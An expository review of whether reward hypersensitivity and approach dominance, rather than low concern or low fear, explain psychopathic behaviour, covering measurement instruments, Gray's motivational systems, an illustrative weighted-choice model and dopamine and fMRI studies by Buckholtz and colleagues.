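# Reward hypersensitivity and approach dominance as an explanation of psychopathic behavior

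## Psychopathy, its two groups of traits and the brain's reward system

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines manipulation, callousness and shallow emotion with impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behavior. The medical primer *Psychopathy* (2021) puts its prevalence at about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners. Coid and Yang found that people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population of Great Britain but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026) use this finding in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* to argue that the disorder is a matter for public health as well as for prisons.

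Most explanations of psychopathy involve a deficit. On the low-concern account, the harm comes mainly from weak or absent concern for other people. Another long-standing view attributes psychopathy to a lack of fear. A rival explanation is reward hypersensitivity, an unusually strong response of the brain or of behavior to reward or the prospect of it. This would produce approach dominance, a balance of motives in which the pull toward reward regularly outweighs fear of punishment and concern for others, even when a person has some of both. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how psychologists measure psychopathy and what it means for a brain to respond to reward.

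### Psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic description of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His patients came across as confident, sociable and well adjusted, and only their conduct over time revealed the disorder. According to Noba's teaching module *Psychopathy*, Cleckley did not think them inherently cruel. The harm they did was more often nonphysical and came from impulsive self-centeredness. Writers who studied crime in the same period put more emphasis on coldness and predation.

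Psychologists now sort the features of psychopathy into two groups. Interpersonal-affective traits are charm, manipulation, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Impulsive-antisocial traits are impulsiveness, irresponsibility, aggression and rule-breaking. The labels vary between papers. *Addiction and the Dark Triad of Personality* (Jauk and Dieterich, 2019) lists "factor 1" and "primary psychopathic traits" as other names for the interpersonal-affective group, and "factor 2" and "secondary psychopathic traits" for the impulsive-antisocial group.

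The first two editions of the DSM, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, followed Cleckley. The third edition replaced his description with antisocial personality disorder (ASPD). Its criteria are concrete behaviors, such as fighting, lying and truancy in childhood and repeated rule-breaking and irresponsibility in adulthood. The aim was to make diagnosis more reliable, but the criteria barely cover charm, selfishness or shallow feeling.

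ASPD is therefore the broader category. *Cultivating conscience* gives its prevalence as 2–3% in the general population, 47% among male prisoners and 21% among female prisoners. Chinchilla and colleagues use a conservative estimate that one third of people with ASPD are high in psychopathic traits, and note that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria for ASPD. A study of people with ASPD is thus largely a study of the impulsive-antisocial traits alone.

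Statistical evidence suggests that psychopathy lies on a continuum with normal personality rather than forming a separate category. Prosser, Friston and colleagues (2018) reach this conclusion in *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* after reviewing tests on both clinicians' ratings and questionnaires. An earlier Canadian study of mentally disordered offenders found evidence for a distinct category, but according to *The 'antisocial' person* it held for the impulsive-antisocial traits rather than the interpersonal-affective ones, and later critics questioned the methods. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, any cut-off score is a convention, and it is reasonable to study the traits in ordinary volunteers, though a relation that holds among people with mild scores might not hold among those with severe ones.

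### Two instruments that only partly agree

Researchers who work with prisoners mostly use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the file and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off is 30. In the scoring key on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* page, eight items count toward the interpersonal-affective factor, nine toward the impulsive-antisocial factor, and three only toward the total. A person therefore needs at least 6 points from the interpersonal-affective items and at least 8 from the impulsive-antisocial items to reach 30. Because everyone above the cut-off has some traits from both groups, comparing them with prisoners below it cannot, by itself, show which group of traits is responsible for a difference.

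Kennealy, Skeem and Lilienfeld (2020), in *Clarifying Conceptions Underlying Adult Psychopathy Measures*, point out that a rater using the checklist may infer callousness from the way an offender talks about crimes and victims, and from file reports of violence. Where that happens, the low-concern account is partly circular if it explains the violence by the callousness.

The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, or PPI, is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Its designers wanted something usable outside prisons, so they wrote items about personality and left out criminal acts. The original has 187 items and the revised version 154, in eight subscales. Seven of the eight form two factors:

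- Fearless dominance combines social confidence, fearlessness and immunity to stress. One item reads "if you are bored with life, risk it."
- Impulsive antisociality, which many papers call self-centered impulsivity, combines egocentric manipulation, rebelliousness, lack of planning and a habit of blaming others.

The eighth subscale, coldheartedness, measures callousness and a lack of feeling for others. It belongs to neither factor, and studies often leave it out. In *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network*, Miller and Lynam (2011) call this omission unfortunate because coldheartedness is central to traditional descriptions of psychopathy. It is also the part of the questionnaire closest to the low-concern account.

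It is tempting to match the factors up in pairs, with fearless dominance standing in for the PCL-R's interpersonal-affective traits. The correlations do not support this. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Marcus and colleagues pooled studies covering 5,432 people and obtained these averages, which Kennealy and colleagues report:

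| PPI factor | PCL-R interpersonal-affective traits | PCL-R impulsive-antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | .21 | .15 |
| Impulsive antisociality | .20 | .41 |

Fearless dominance shares about 4% of its variation with the PCL-R traits it is supposed to represent, and impulsive antisociality shares just as much with them. The overlap is small partly because a self-description and a rater's judgment from files will never agree closely, but the content also differs. Across 61 samples, Miller and Lynam found that fearless dominance correlated positively with extraversion (r = .50) and negatively with neuroticism (r = −.50) but had almost no relation to aggression (−.04) or empathy (−.09), so a person high in it may simply be bold and calm. Impulsive antisociality had a clear relation to aggression (.42) and a modest negative one to empathy (−.23).

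Researchers dispute whether boldness belongs in psychopathy. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) argue that it does in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy*. They cite a study that divided prisoners with high PCL-R scores into an emotionally stable group and an aggressive, distressed group. The groups differed strongly in fearless dominance, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers estimated fearless dominance from the same personality scales they had used to form the groups. A second study provides better evidence, because the social-confidence subscale, which largely avoids this problem, still distinguished a low-anxiety group from a high-anxiety one. Boldness therefore seems to mark one variety of psychopathy, but that does not mean it measures callousness. Confusion on this point persists. *The association between interoception and psychopathic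 traits*, for example, still describes fearless dominance as highly correlated with the interpersonal-affective factor.

Because of this mismatch, if a brain response to reward correlates with impulsive antisociality but not with fearless dominance, that is no evidence about whether the response correlates with coldness or lack of remorse.

The two factors also correlate more strongly in the PCL-R (about .5) than in the PPI (.05). Researchers can therefore study each PPI factor nearly on its own, but they have to separate the PCL-R factors statistically.

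### Wanting, liking and the ventral striatum

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. One important group of dopamine cells sits in the midbrain and sends fibers forward to the striatum. The lower part of the striatum, the ventral striatum, includes a small structure called the nucleus accumbens. The ventral striatum responds to rewards and to signs that a reward may be coming, and it is the main brain region in the case for reward hypersensitivity.

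Experiments that measured rats' immediate, untrained reactions to the taste of food showed that dopamine is unnecessary for the pleasure reaction. The results changed the minds of Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, addiction researchers who, like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, had believed that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains that addiction should have raised doubts earlier. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, people with addictions should enjoy their drugs more and get by on less, which nobody thinks is true of addiction.

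Berridge and Robinson therefore separated "liking," the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting," the pull that a reward and the cues for it exert. They keep the quotation marks because a person can "want" something in this sense without a considered desire for it or a goal in view. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes them as saying that the strength of the urge depends on how closely the cue is tied to a reward and on the state of the dopamine system at that moment. The same cue can therefore pull harder on one day than on another.

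In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls distinguishes wanting from liking less sharply. He holds that the same reward both drives the effort to get it and produces the emotion when it arrives, so wanting and liking ordinarily go together. His view is compatible with the sharper distinction if the two separate mainly in unusual conditions such as addiction. If they can separate in psychopathy, people with an overactive appetitive drive, the motivation to obtain things like money, drugs or sex, would not necessarily enjoy those things more.

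Experiments try to use timing to separate wanting a reward from liking it. In a typical task, a cue tells the participant that a quick button press can win money. A few seconds later, the participant presses the button and the screen shows the result. Reward anticipation is the period after the cue, and reward receipt is the moment when the outcome appears. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* links anticipation to "wanting" and the outcome to "liking." This is useful only as a rough guide, because the outcome also shows participants whether they did well, and the brain may be responding to that information. A person can show a strong response in one period and an ordinary one in the other, so researchers need to specify which period they mean by "the reward response."

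### What scans and correlations can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When nerve cells in a region become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood arrives over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects it because oxygen changes how blood behaves in a magnetic field. Researchers compare this signal between conditions, such as waiting for a chance to win money and waiting for nothing. A "stronger response" in an fMRI study is a larger difference in the signal between two such conditions, not a measurement of dopamine.

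Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure brain chemistry more directly. Researchers inject a slightly radioactive tracer that attaches to a chosen target, such as dopamine receptors, and detectors around the head map where it collects. If a drug then makes cells release dopamine, the dopamine competes with the tracer for the receptors, so less tracer binds. Researchers use the drop to estimate how much dopamine the cells released. Because PET averages over many minutes, it cannot separate the brain's response to a cue from its response to the outcome that follows seconds later.

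Most of the evidence is correlational, showing that people with higher scores on some trait tend to have a larger response. If a large and careful study fails to find the correlation a theory predicts, that can count against the theory. But a correlation cannot show whether the trait or the response came first, or whether something else produced both. Early neglect is one possible common cause. *Born this way?* (Frazier, Ferreira and Gonzales, 2019) describes research linking it to higher baseline dopamine and greater sensitivity to stimulant drugs, and neglect is also common in the histories of people with psychopathic traits. Yet only 17 of the 50 biological studies in the review took any account of the participants' environment, and none considered the effects of living in an institution.

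Drug use is another complication. Jauk and Dieterich tentatively conclude that psychopathic traits go with stronger responses to money and drugs in people with no history of drug use, and with weaker responses to drug cues in people with a long one. Samples with different drug histories could therefore produce opposite results that are both correct. Conflicting findings are common in any case. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues, 2020) covers 118 MRI studies, including one that found the nucleus accumbens 13% smaller in psychopathy and another that found it enlarged.

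Approach dominance is even harder to test, because it is a claim about the relative strength of competing motives within one person. A scan of the brain's response to money measures only the response to reward, not the strength of any fear or sympathy that competes with it.

### Too little of one thing or too much of another

Earlier theorists had already divided along these lines. In 1964, the McCords made lovelessness and guiltlessness the core of psychopathy, although they also described people driven by uncontrolled desires. David Lykken saw psychopathy as a deficit of fear and tied it to a weak inhibition system, which in Jeffrey Gray's theory of motivation holds back behavior likely to bring punishment. Benjamin Karpman thought there were two conditions, primary psychopathy, in which conscience is virtually absent, and secondary psychopathy, in which impulsiveness and disturbed emotion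 drive the behavior. He believed that people with the secondary form have the foundation for a conscience, "though prevented from functioning."

Kennealy and colleagues tested which of these descriptions the instruments fit. They predicted how each conception of psychopathy should relate to 14 other measures and compared the predictions with data from 1,281 offenders. PPI totals came closest to the McCords' loveless psychopath. PCL-R totals came closest to Karpman's secondary type, which the researchers had not expected. These correlations do not prove that high scorers on the PCL-R have a working conscience, but they make it unsafe to assume that a high scorer lacks one.

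Harmful behavior may come from too little concern for others, too little fear, too strong a pull toward reward, or some mixture of these, and the behavior alone does not show which. Someone who keeps gambling through heavy losses may be drawn too strongly to the winnings, or may show punishment insensitivity, which means that losses, pain or threats only weakly affect what a person does next. Someone who cheats a friend for money may not care about the friend, or may care but want the money more.

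## How a strong approach drive could produce antisocial behavior

### Gray's two systems

Reward-based theories of psychopathy mostly go back to Jeffrey Gray, who studied how animals learn and how drugs relieve anxiety. Gray proposed that two brain systems compete to guide behavior. The behavioral activation system (BAS) starts behavior in response to signs that a reward is available. The behavioral inhibition system (BIS), which Lykken thought was weak in psychopathy, responds to signs of punishment. According to *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, each system inhibits the other, so a threat of punishment weakens the pursuit of reward.

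Gray placed the inhibition system in the septum and hippocampus, two connected regions deep in the brain. Animals with damage there are worse at passive avoidance, or holding back an action that would bring punishment. They still try to escape punishment, and are often better at active avoidance, or taking an action that prevents it. Anti-anxiety drugs have similar effects.

The behavioral activation system (BAS) and the behavioral inhibition system (BIS) oppose each other, so behavior depends on their relative strength. A person might pursue rewards recklessly because the BAS is strong, or because the BIS is too weak to restrain an ordinary BAS.

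Fowles (1980) argued that a weak behavioral inhibition system (BIS) alone could explain both the behavior and the bodily responses of people with primary psychopathy. They pursue rewards and act against threats much as other people do, but they do badly at passive avoidance and at extinction, which means giving up a behavior that is no longer rewarded.

He also proposed a way to observe the two systems separately. Heart rate rises with activity in the BAS, and skin conductance, which depends on sweating, rises with activity in the BIS. A person with a weak BIS should therefore show a normal change in heart rate when offered a reward but an unusually small change in skin conductance under threat. The older idea that arousal is a single general quantity failed when researchers compared people on several physiological measures, as *Arousal, Gray's theory of anxiety, and the etiology of psychopathy*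 (2024) recounts.

In the weak behavioral inhibition system (BIS) theory, approach can dominate without reward hypersensitivity, because a person who responds normally to reward has little inhibition to oppose that response. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026) report in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* that Gray and his collaborator Neil McNaughton discussed this explanation at length but never accepted it.

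### Theories of imbalance

Quay (1993), in *The psychobiology of undersocialized aggressive conduct disorder*, described the disorder of aggressive young people with weak social ties as a dominance of the reward system (BAS) over the BIS. Dominance is relative, so it could result from an overactive BAS or a weak BIS.

The evidence Quay reviewed does not establish whether the cause is a strong approach drive or weak inhibition. One finding was that these young people keep responding for a reward when they should stop, which fits either explanation. Another was a weak skin-conductance response, which Fowles had tied to the BIS. Quay also cited signs that noradrenaline and serotonin, two other chemical messengers, were working inefficiently. Gray's inhibition system receives input from cells that use such messengers, so this too suggests weak inhibition at least as much as a strong drive.

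Arnett's review *Autonomic responsivity in psychopaths* proposed that psychopaths have a "motivational imbalance," in which they respond too little to punishment and too much to reward. According to *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, many studies support the weak response to unpleasant events, but few have tested for excessive arousal in response to reward, and their results conflict.

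Dickison and colleagues tested Gray's systems more directly, by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They advertised in Dunedin, New Zealand, for people with features such as criminal convictions, impulsiveness or a talent for conning others, and analyzed data from 231 volunteers. They measured the response to reward by having participants choose one of two doors and then win 50 cents or lose 25. They measured inhibition by having participants respond to an arrow unless a tone signaled them to stop. On the critical trials, the tone came when people managed to stop about half the time, so the urges to go and to stop were closely matched.

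The researchers calculated 16 correlations between four groups of psychopathic traits and the brain measures. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In unplanned follow-up analyses, the people highest in disinhibition, which roughly corresponds to the impulsive-antisocial traits, had a stronger inhibition signal than the others and a weaker response to reward than the people lowest in disinhibition. These differences are the opposite of what a weak BIS and reward hypersensitivity would predict.

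These results are weak evidence against both theories. The follow-up analyses were exploratory, and scalp electrodes mostly pick up activity near the surface of the brain, far from the ventral striatum. The doors task measured responses to receiving a reward, so it did not test whether the same people respond unusually strongly when anticipating one.

Questionnaires named after Gray's systems cannot replace such measurements. Dickison and colleagues note that the most widely used BIS scale has no items about inhibiting behavior, and that 40% of its items concern worry. A low score on it may mean only that a person worries little.

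### Reward seeking as compensation

A weak response to reward would fit the theory of the American psychiatrist C. Robert Cloninger, who proposed almost the reverse of a strong BAS. *A systematic method for clinical description and classification of personality variants* (1987) describes personality along three dimensions: novelty seeking, harm avoidance and reward dependence. Cloninger connected high novelty seeking with low dopamine activity at rest. On this view, people seek excitement to make up for an underactive system. *Neurogenetic adaptive mechanisms in alcoholism*, also from 1987, applies the same framework to drinking and treats the search for alcohol as a special case of exploring for rewards.

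Later researchers developed the idea of compensation in two ways. *Underlying Mechanisms of Gene–Environment Interactions in Externalizing Behavior* suggests that a child who gets little from ordinary rewards has less reason to learn the behavior that earns them. The child may also look for stronger stimulation and ignore the risks. The review cites a study of aggressive boys with conduct problems whose hearts did not react to the chance to win money. If heart activity tracks the BAS, as Fowles proposed, those boys had a weak BAS.

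The response to reward might be inaccurate as well as weak. *Raging Hormones* describes a model in which the brain represents rewards poorly, so the person keeps misjudging what an action will bring. The resulting disappointments cause frustration, which raises the risk of aggression. The model would explain angry outbursts better than calmly planned fraud.

Low activity at rest does not rule out a large response to a particular cue. *Midbrain Dopamine Receptor Availability Is Inversely Associated with Novelty-Seeking Traits in Humans* (Zald, Cowan and colleagues, 2008) quotes Cloninger's definition of novelty seeking, which includes intense excitement at "cues for potential rewards." The theories conflict more clearly over ordinary rewards. The chance to win a modest sum should produce an unusually large response in someone who is hypersensitive to reward, but a small one in someone who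 is compensating for low sensitivity.

### The model of Buckholtz and colleagues

In 2010 Joshua Buckholtz, David Zald and colleagues at Vanderbilt University linked impulsive antisociality on the PPI to stronger responses to reward. To explain the link, they proposed that some people have a stable tendency to release unusually large amounts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when something stimulates the dopamine system. Everyday rewards would therefore activate these people's reward circuitry too strongly, and their larger response while anticipating a reward would give them a stronger motive to obtain it.

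They suggested two possible causes for the excess dopamine. The dopamine cells in the midbrain may be over-reactive, firing larger bursts in response to anything that might be rewarding. Alternatively, the inhibition that normally restrains those cells may be too weak, perhaps as part of a wider failure of inhibition in the brain. The first cause would mainly affect the pursuit of reward, whereas a wider failure of inhibition should also weaken control over other impulses.

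Zald and colleagues had already found a plausible form of weak dopamine regulation. Dopamine cells carry receptors for their own dopamine, called autoreceptors. When a cell releases dopamine near its cell body, these receptors slow its firing. A cell with fewer autoreceptors is slowed less and should release more dopamine when something excites it. Rats that respond strongly to new surroundings show this pattern.

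The researchers gave 34 healthy adults a novelty-seeking questionnaire and used PET to measure the dopamine receptors available in the midbrain, most of which are probably autoreceptors. People who scored higher on novelty seeking had fewer available receptors, with an average correlation of −.44 across the area that showed this relationship. The researchers considered whether high scorers might have fewer dopamine cells, which would suit a theory of underactivity, but this seemed unlikely because patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine cells, tend to become less novelty-seeking. The study did not measure psychopathy or dopamine release, and its link to antisocial behavior is indirect. It also makes the two proposed causes harder to separate, because autoreceptors regulate the dopamine cell and are also part of it.

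To explain psychopathic aggression, Buckholtz and colleagues proposed that a strong reward response acts together with reduced sensitivity in brain regions that help a person detect others' emotions and learn from unpleasant outcomes. The combination could produce instrumental aggression, which means hurting someone as a means to an end. Because the proposal includes deficits in responding to others and learning from punishment, it is not a pure approach theory. Their scans tested only the reward response, and they took the deficits from earlier research.

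They also suggested that aggression may itself be rewarding, somewhat as drugs are. If so, a hypersensitive reward system could encourage violence even when there is nothing else to gain from it.

In *Psychopaths’ brains wired to seek rewards*, a VUMC News article about the work from Vanderbilt's medical center, Zald says that the draw of the carrot "overwhelms the sense of risk, or concern about the stick." This explanation attributes approach dominance to a strong drive and doesn't mention reduced sensitivity to other people's emotions. Buckholtz adds that people with psychopathic traits may be unable to shift their attention from a possible reward until they get it. If so, a person might be able to feel concern but be little influenced by it while a reward is in view.

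### A weighted-choice model

A simple model makes it easier to see what these theories predict. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of anyone's motives. Suppose that a person commits a harmful act when

a × R > s × H + p × P

Here R is the gain from the act, H is the harm to another person and P is the punishment the actor expects. The weights a, s and p represent how much the actor cares about reward, harm to the other person and punishment.

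Let R be 10, H be 8 and P be 4. If all three weights are 1, the person compares a gain of 10 with deterrents totaling 12 and refrains. If a doubles to 2, the gain rises to 20 and the person acts. If a stays at 1 but s falls to 0.2, the deterrents fall to 5.6 and the person also acts. An observer who sees only the harmful act therefore cannot tell whether it came from a strong drive or weak concern.

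The act doesn't require extreme weights either. With the other weights at 1, any a above 1.2 is enough, as is any s below 0.75 or any p below 0.5. Smaller changes can also combine. A person with only an a of 1.1 would refrain, as would a person with only an s of 0.85, but someone with both would act, because the gain would be 11 and the costs 10.8. Buckholtz and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind, in which a stronger drive and a weaker response to others both contribute.

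The choice depends only on the ratios of the weights. Tripling all three weights changes the comparison from 10 against 12 to 30 against 36, and the person still refrains. So "caring less about others" and "caring more about money" can describe the same choices.

Psychologists meet this problem in real experiments. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe a task in which participants choose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks. In some trials the participant receives the shocks, and in others an anonymous stranger does. The researchers calculate the value of the more harmful option as

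V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion. A κ of 0.5 gives a unit of money and a shock equal weight. Translated into the weights of the illustration, and leaving punishment aside, doubling a lowers κ from 0.5 to one third. Halving s lowers it to one third as well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty: κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, so it cannot by itself reveal the process behind a choice.

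The trials with shocks to oneself help distinguish a strong drive for money from low concern for the stranger. A person with a strong drive for money should accept more shocks in both kinds of trial, whereas a person with low concern should accept more only when the stranger receives them. Most participants in these experiments demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves.

*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) made a similar comparison in patients with dementia. Patients who were less averse to harming others were rated more callous and egocentric, but not more antisocial. Callous traits were also associated with less aversion to harming oneself, though that result was only just statistically significant. The results therefore don't completely separate low concern for others from a general lack of aversion to harm. Traits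 that accompany dementia may also have different causes from lifelong psychopathy.

In brain scans from the shock experiments, people who were especially reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain showed a weaker response in the upper (dorsal) striatum to money earned by shocking the stranger than to money earned by shocking themselves. The researchers found no region where a stronger response to the stranger's pain, relative to the participant's own, predicted this reluctance. Concern for others may therefore work partly by making money earned by harming them less attractive. A person without that concern could respond strongly to such money while responding normally to reward in general, so researchers testing for reward hypersensitivity need rewards that can be earned without hurting anyone.

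### Choices that separate the explanations

Three kinds of choice can separate a strong drive from low concern, or show why a common test fails to.

In the later-loss test, a person can accept a gain of 10 now followed by a loss of 12 later. Nobody else is involved, so s has no effect, and a person with ordinary weights and a person with low concern both decline. A person whose a is 2 compares 20 with 12 and accepts. Punishment insensitivity would produce the same choice, since a low p reduces the weight given to the later loss.

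The kind of loss also matters. If the reward and the loss are both money, and *a* doubles the value of all money, the comparison becomes 20 against 24 and the person with the strong drive declines too. The test works if the loss is something else, such as pain or detention, or if *a* applies only to rewards close at hand. The second possibility fits the idea that cues trigger "wanting," because a reward close at hand provides a cue and a loss next month does not.

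In the effort test, a person can spend 3 units of effort to relieve a harm of 8 to someone else. The benefit of helping is s × 8, and a doesn't affect the choice because there is no reward to win or give up. People with ordinary weights and people with a strong drive both help. A person whose s is 0.2 refuses because the benefit is 1.6, which is less than the effort of 3.

*Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports one such experiment, in which people were equally willing to exert physical effort to reduce pain for themselves and for a stranger. Testing both cases is useful because someone who refuses in both may simply dislike effort. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found that participants were less willing to click boxes on a screen to win money for another person than for themselves, but declining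 to earn a stranger some money is weaker evidence of low concern than declining to spare a stranger pain.

The effort of helping must not take time away from something rewarding. If the participant could have spent the same minutes earning money, helping also means giving up a reward, and a strong approach drive becomes a reason to refuse.

The money test is the same as the effort test except that helping costs 5 units of money. A person with ordinary weights helps, since 8 is more than 5. A person with low concern refuses, since 1.6 is less than 5. The person with the strong drive now refuses too, because doubling a makes the money worth 10. Generosity games played for money therefore cannot separate the two explanations, which is a serious limitation because most earlier studies of what people give up to help others varied only the amount of money, according to *Effort produces after-effects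 costly for others but valued for self* (2026).

Comparing the same people across all the choices is more informative than looking at any one choice. Each cell below gives the weighted value of acting or helping, followed by the weighted cost. The last row adds a person who is insensitive to punishment.

| Person | Harmful act | Later-loss test | Effort test | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all weights 1) | 10 against 12: refrains | 10 against 12: declines | 8 against 3: helps | 8 against 5: helps |
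| Strong drive (a = 2) | 20 against 12: acts | 20 against 12: accepts | 8 against 3: helps | 8 against 10: refuses |
| Low concern (s = 0.2) | 10 against 5.6: acts | 10 against 12: declines | 1.6 against 3: refuses | 1.6 against 5: refuses |
| Punishment insensitivity (p = 0.4) | 10 against 9.6: acts | 10 against 4.8: accepts | 8 against 3: helps | 8 against 5: helps |

All three unusual people commit the harmful act, but they choose differently on the tests. The money test distinguishes the strong drive from punishment insensitivity.

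Mixed cases are harder to detect. The person with an a of 1.1 and an s of 0.85 commits the harmful act but makes the same choices as an ordinary person on all three tests. Researchers would have to vary the amounts to find the point at which each participant's choice changes. Someone with low concern and punishment insensitivity would also look much like someone with low concern and a strong drive, since each would accept the later loss and refuse to help. Researchers could tell them apart by offering choices with a possible loss but no possible gain.

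The model also treats the weights as fixed, but they may not be. In Gray's theory, the activation and inhibition systems suppress each other, and Buckholtz suggests that a possible reward draws attention away from everything else. Either effect could temporarily lower s or p when a reward is available. The same person might then respond normally to someone's distress in a laboratory but ignore it during a robbery. Researchers could test this by measuring the response to distress with and without a competing reward.

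The table below shows what each explanation predicts on its own. The combined explanation that Buckholtz and colleagues proposed predicts both a strong pull toward reward and weak responses to distress and loss. Evidence of those weak responses therefore cannot refute it, but an ordinary response to reward would count against it.

| Situation | Strong appetitive drive | Low concern | Punishment insensitivity |
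|---|---|---|---|
| Non-social choices | Takes tempting rewards despite larger later costs | Ordinary | Takes risks because later costs carry little weight |
| Costly help | Helps when the cost is effort, but often refuses when it is money or another reward | Often refuses, whatever the cost | Ordinary, or more willing when helping is dangerous |
| Response to another person's distress | Ordinary when no reward competes with it | Weak even when no reward competes with it | Ordinary |
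| Response to loss | Ordinary when there is nothing to win, but easily outweighed by a possible reward | Ordinary | Weak even when there is nothing to win |

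## Dopamine and reward-scanning studies in community volunteers

Buckholtz and colleagues base their model on two experiments with community volunteers who had filled in the PPI. One measured how much dopamine a stimulant drug released in the nucleus accumbens. The other measured how strongly the same region responded when people had a chance to win money.

The researchers expected impulsive antisociality, rather than fearless dominance, to predict both responses, because earlier studies had linked only impulsive antisociality to aggression and drug use. They excluded volunteers with a history of substance abuse because heavy drug use can itself change the dopamine system. Excluding them rules out an important alternative explanation, but people with strong impulsive-antisocial traits often develop drug problems, so those who never have may be unusual.

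### Dopamine release after amphetamine

Thirty volunteers had PET scans on two days, one after taking a placebo and the other after taking amphetamine at 0.43 mg/kg, or about 30 mg for a 70 kg person. The experiment was single-blind, so the volunteers weren't told which they had taken, although a dose of that size is hard to mistake for a placebo. Researchers measured how much dopamine the amphetamine released by how much less the tracer, fallypride, bound on the amphetamine day than on the placebo day.

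Volunteers with higher impulsive antisociality released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of the brain. Fearless dominance had no detectable relation to dopamine release, even at a lenient threshold of P < 0.1 with no correction for multiple tests. The researchers also compared the two correlations directly, using average release across the whole nucleus accumbens, and found that the correlation with impulsive antisociality was significantly stronger on both sides. This comparison is more trustworthy than the paper's scatter plots, which make the relationship look stronger than it is because they show only the parts of the region where the correlation had already passed the threshold.

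Amphetamine mostly works by pushing stored dopamine out of nerve endings, whether or not the cell fires. The result therefore suggests that people high in impulsive antisociality have more dopamine available for release, or weaker control over it. It is weak evidence about whether their dopamine cells fire in larger bursts when they notice an everyday reward, which is the first of the two causes Buckholtz and colleagues suggested. To test that, they needed an experiment with an actual reward.

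### The monetary incentive delay task

They used the monetary incentive delay task, which the psychologist Brian Knutson developed to separate reward anticipation from reward receipt. A participant lies in an fMRI scanner and goes through the same short sequence dozens of times:

1. A shape appears briefly. One kind of shape means that the participant can win money on this trial, and another means that there is nothing to win. Many versions include a third kind, which warns of a possible loss.
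2. The participant waits for about two seconds. This is the anticipation period.
3. A target flashes on the screen for a fraction of a second, and the participant tries to press a button before it disappears.
4. The screen shows whether the press was fast enough and how much money the participant has won. This is the receipt period.

The computer shows the target for less time to people who respond quickly and for more time to people who respond slowly, so that everyone succeeds on about two thirds of trials. Without this adjustment, fast people would win more often, and a difference in brain response might only reflect a difference in winnings.

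Trials with nothing to win serve as the comparison. Participants have to look, wait and press on those trials too, so most of the difference in signal should come from the prospect of money, though some may come from extra effort. Carruzzo, Giarratana and colleagues (2023), in *Neural bases of reward anticipation in healthy individuals*, gave a variant of the task to 84 volunteers, who responded faster when the possible reward was high than when there was none. A person who cares more about the money prepares a faster press, so the scanner records both that preparation and the desire for the money.

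### A response to the prospect of money

In the study by Buckholtz and colleagues, 24 volunteers did the task. In the right nucleus accumbens, the response during anticipation correlated with impulsive antisociality at r = .63. The correlation on the left was .44, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. For fearless dominance, the correlations were −.02 on the right and −.18 on the left. During receipt, neither factor was significantly related to the response in the nucleus accumbens or in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that also responds to rewards.

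A significant correlation during anticipation but not receipt fits the idea of excessive "wanting" without extra "liking." The evidence for that idea is weaker than it may appear, however, because this pattern does not establish that the two correlations differ. Buckholtz and colleagues directly compared the two PPI factors and found a significant difference on the right side, but their article reports no such comparison between anticipation and receipt.

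The researchers also tested whether impulsive antisociality merely reflected a broader trait. They adjusted for a failure to concentrate and think things through (from the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale), novelty seeking (from Cloninger's questionnaire), and extraversion. Impulsive antisociality still predicted both dopamine release and the response to the prospect of money. However, statistical adjustment works poorly in a sample this small because the overlapping traits are hard to separate.

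Eighteen people completed both experiments. Those who released more dopamine after amphetamine tended to have a stronger response in the right nucleus accumbens while anticipating money (r = .49). This is the study's only direct evidence that the drug result and the money result reflect the same thing. The published P value of .02 matches a one-sided test, which looks only for a positive correlation. A two-sided test, which the researchers seem to have used for their other correlations, gives about .04. The 95% confidence interval runs from .03 to .78, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

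The same calculation is worth doing for the main result. Correlations near 1 vary less from sample to sample than correlations near 0, so statisticians first convert r to a scale on which the uncertainty is roughly constant:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A correlation of .63 corresponds to a Fisher z of 0.741. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people, so it is 0.218 for 24 people. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.314 to 1.169 for z, or .30 to .82 for the correlation.

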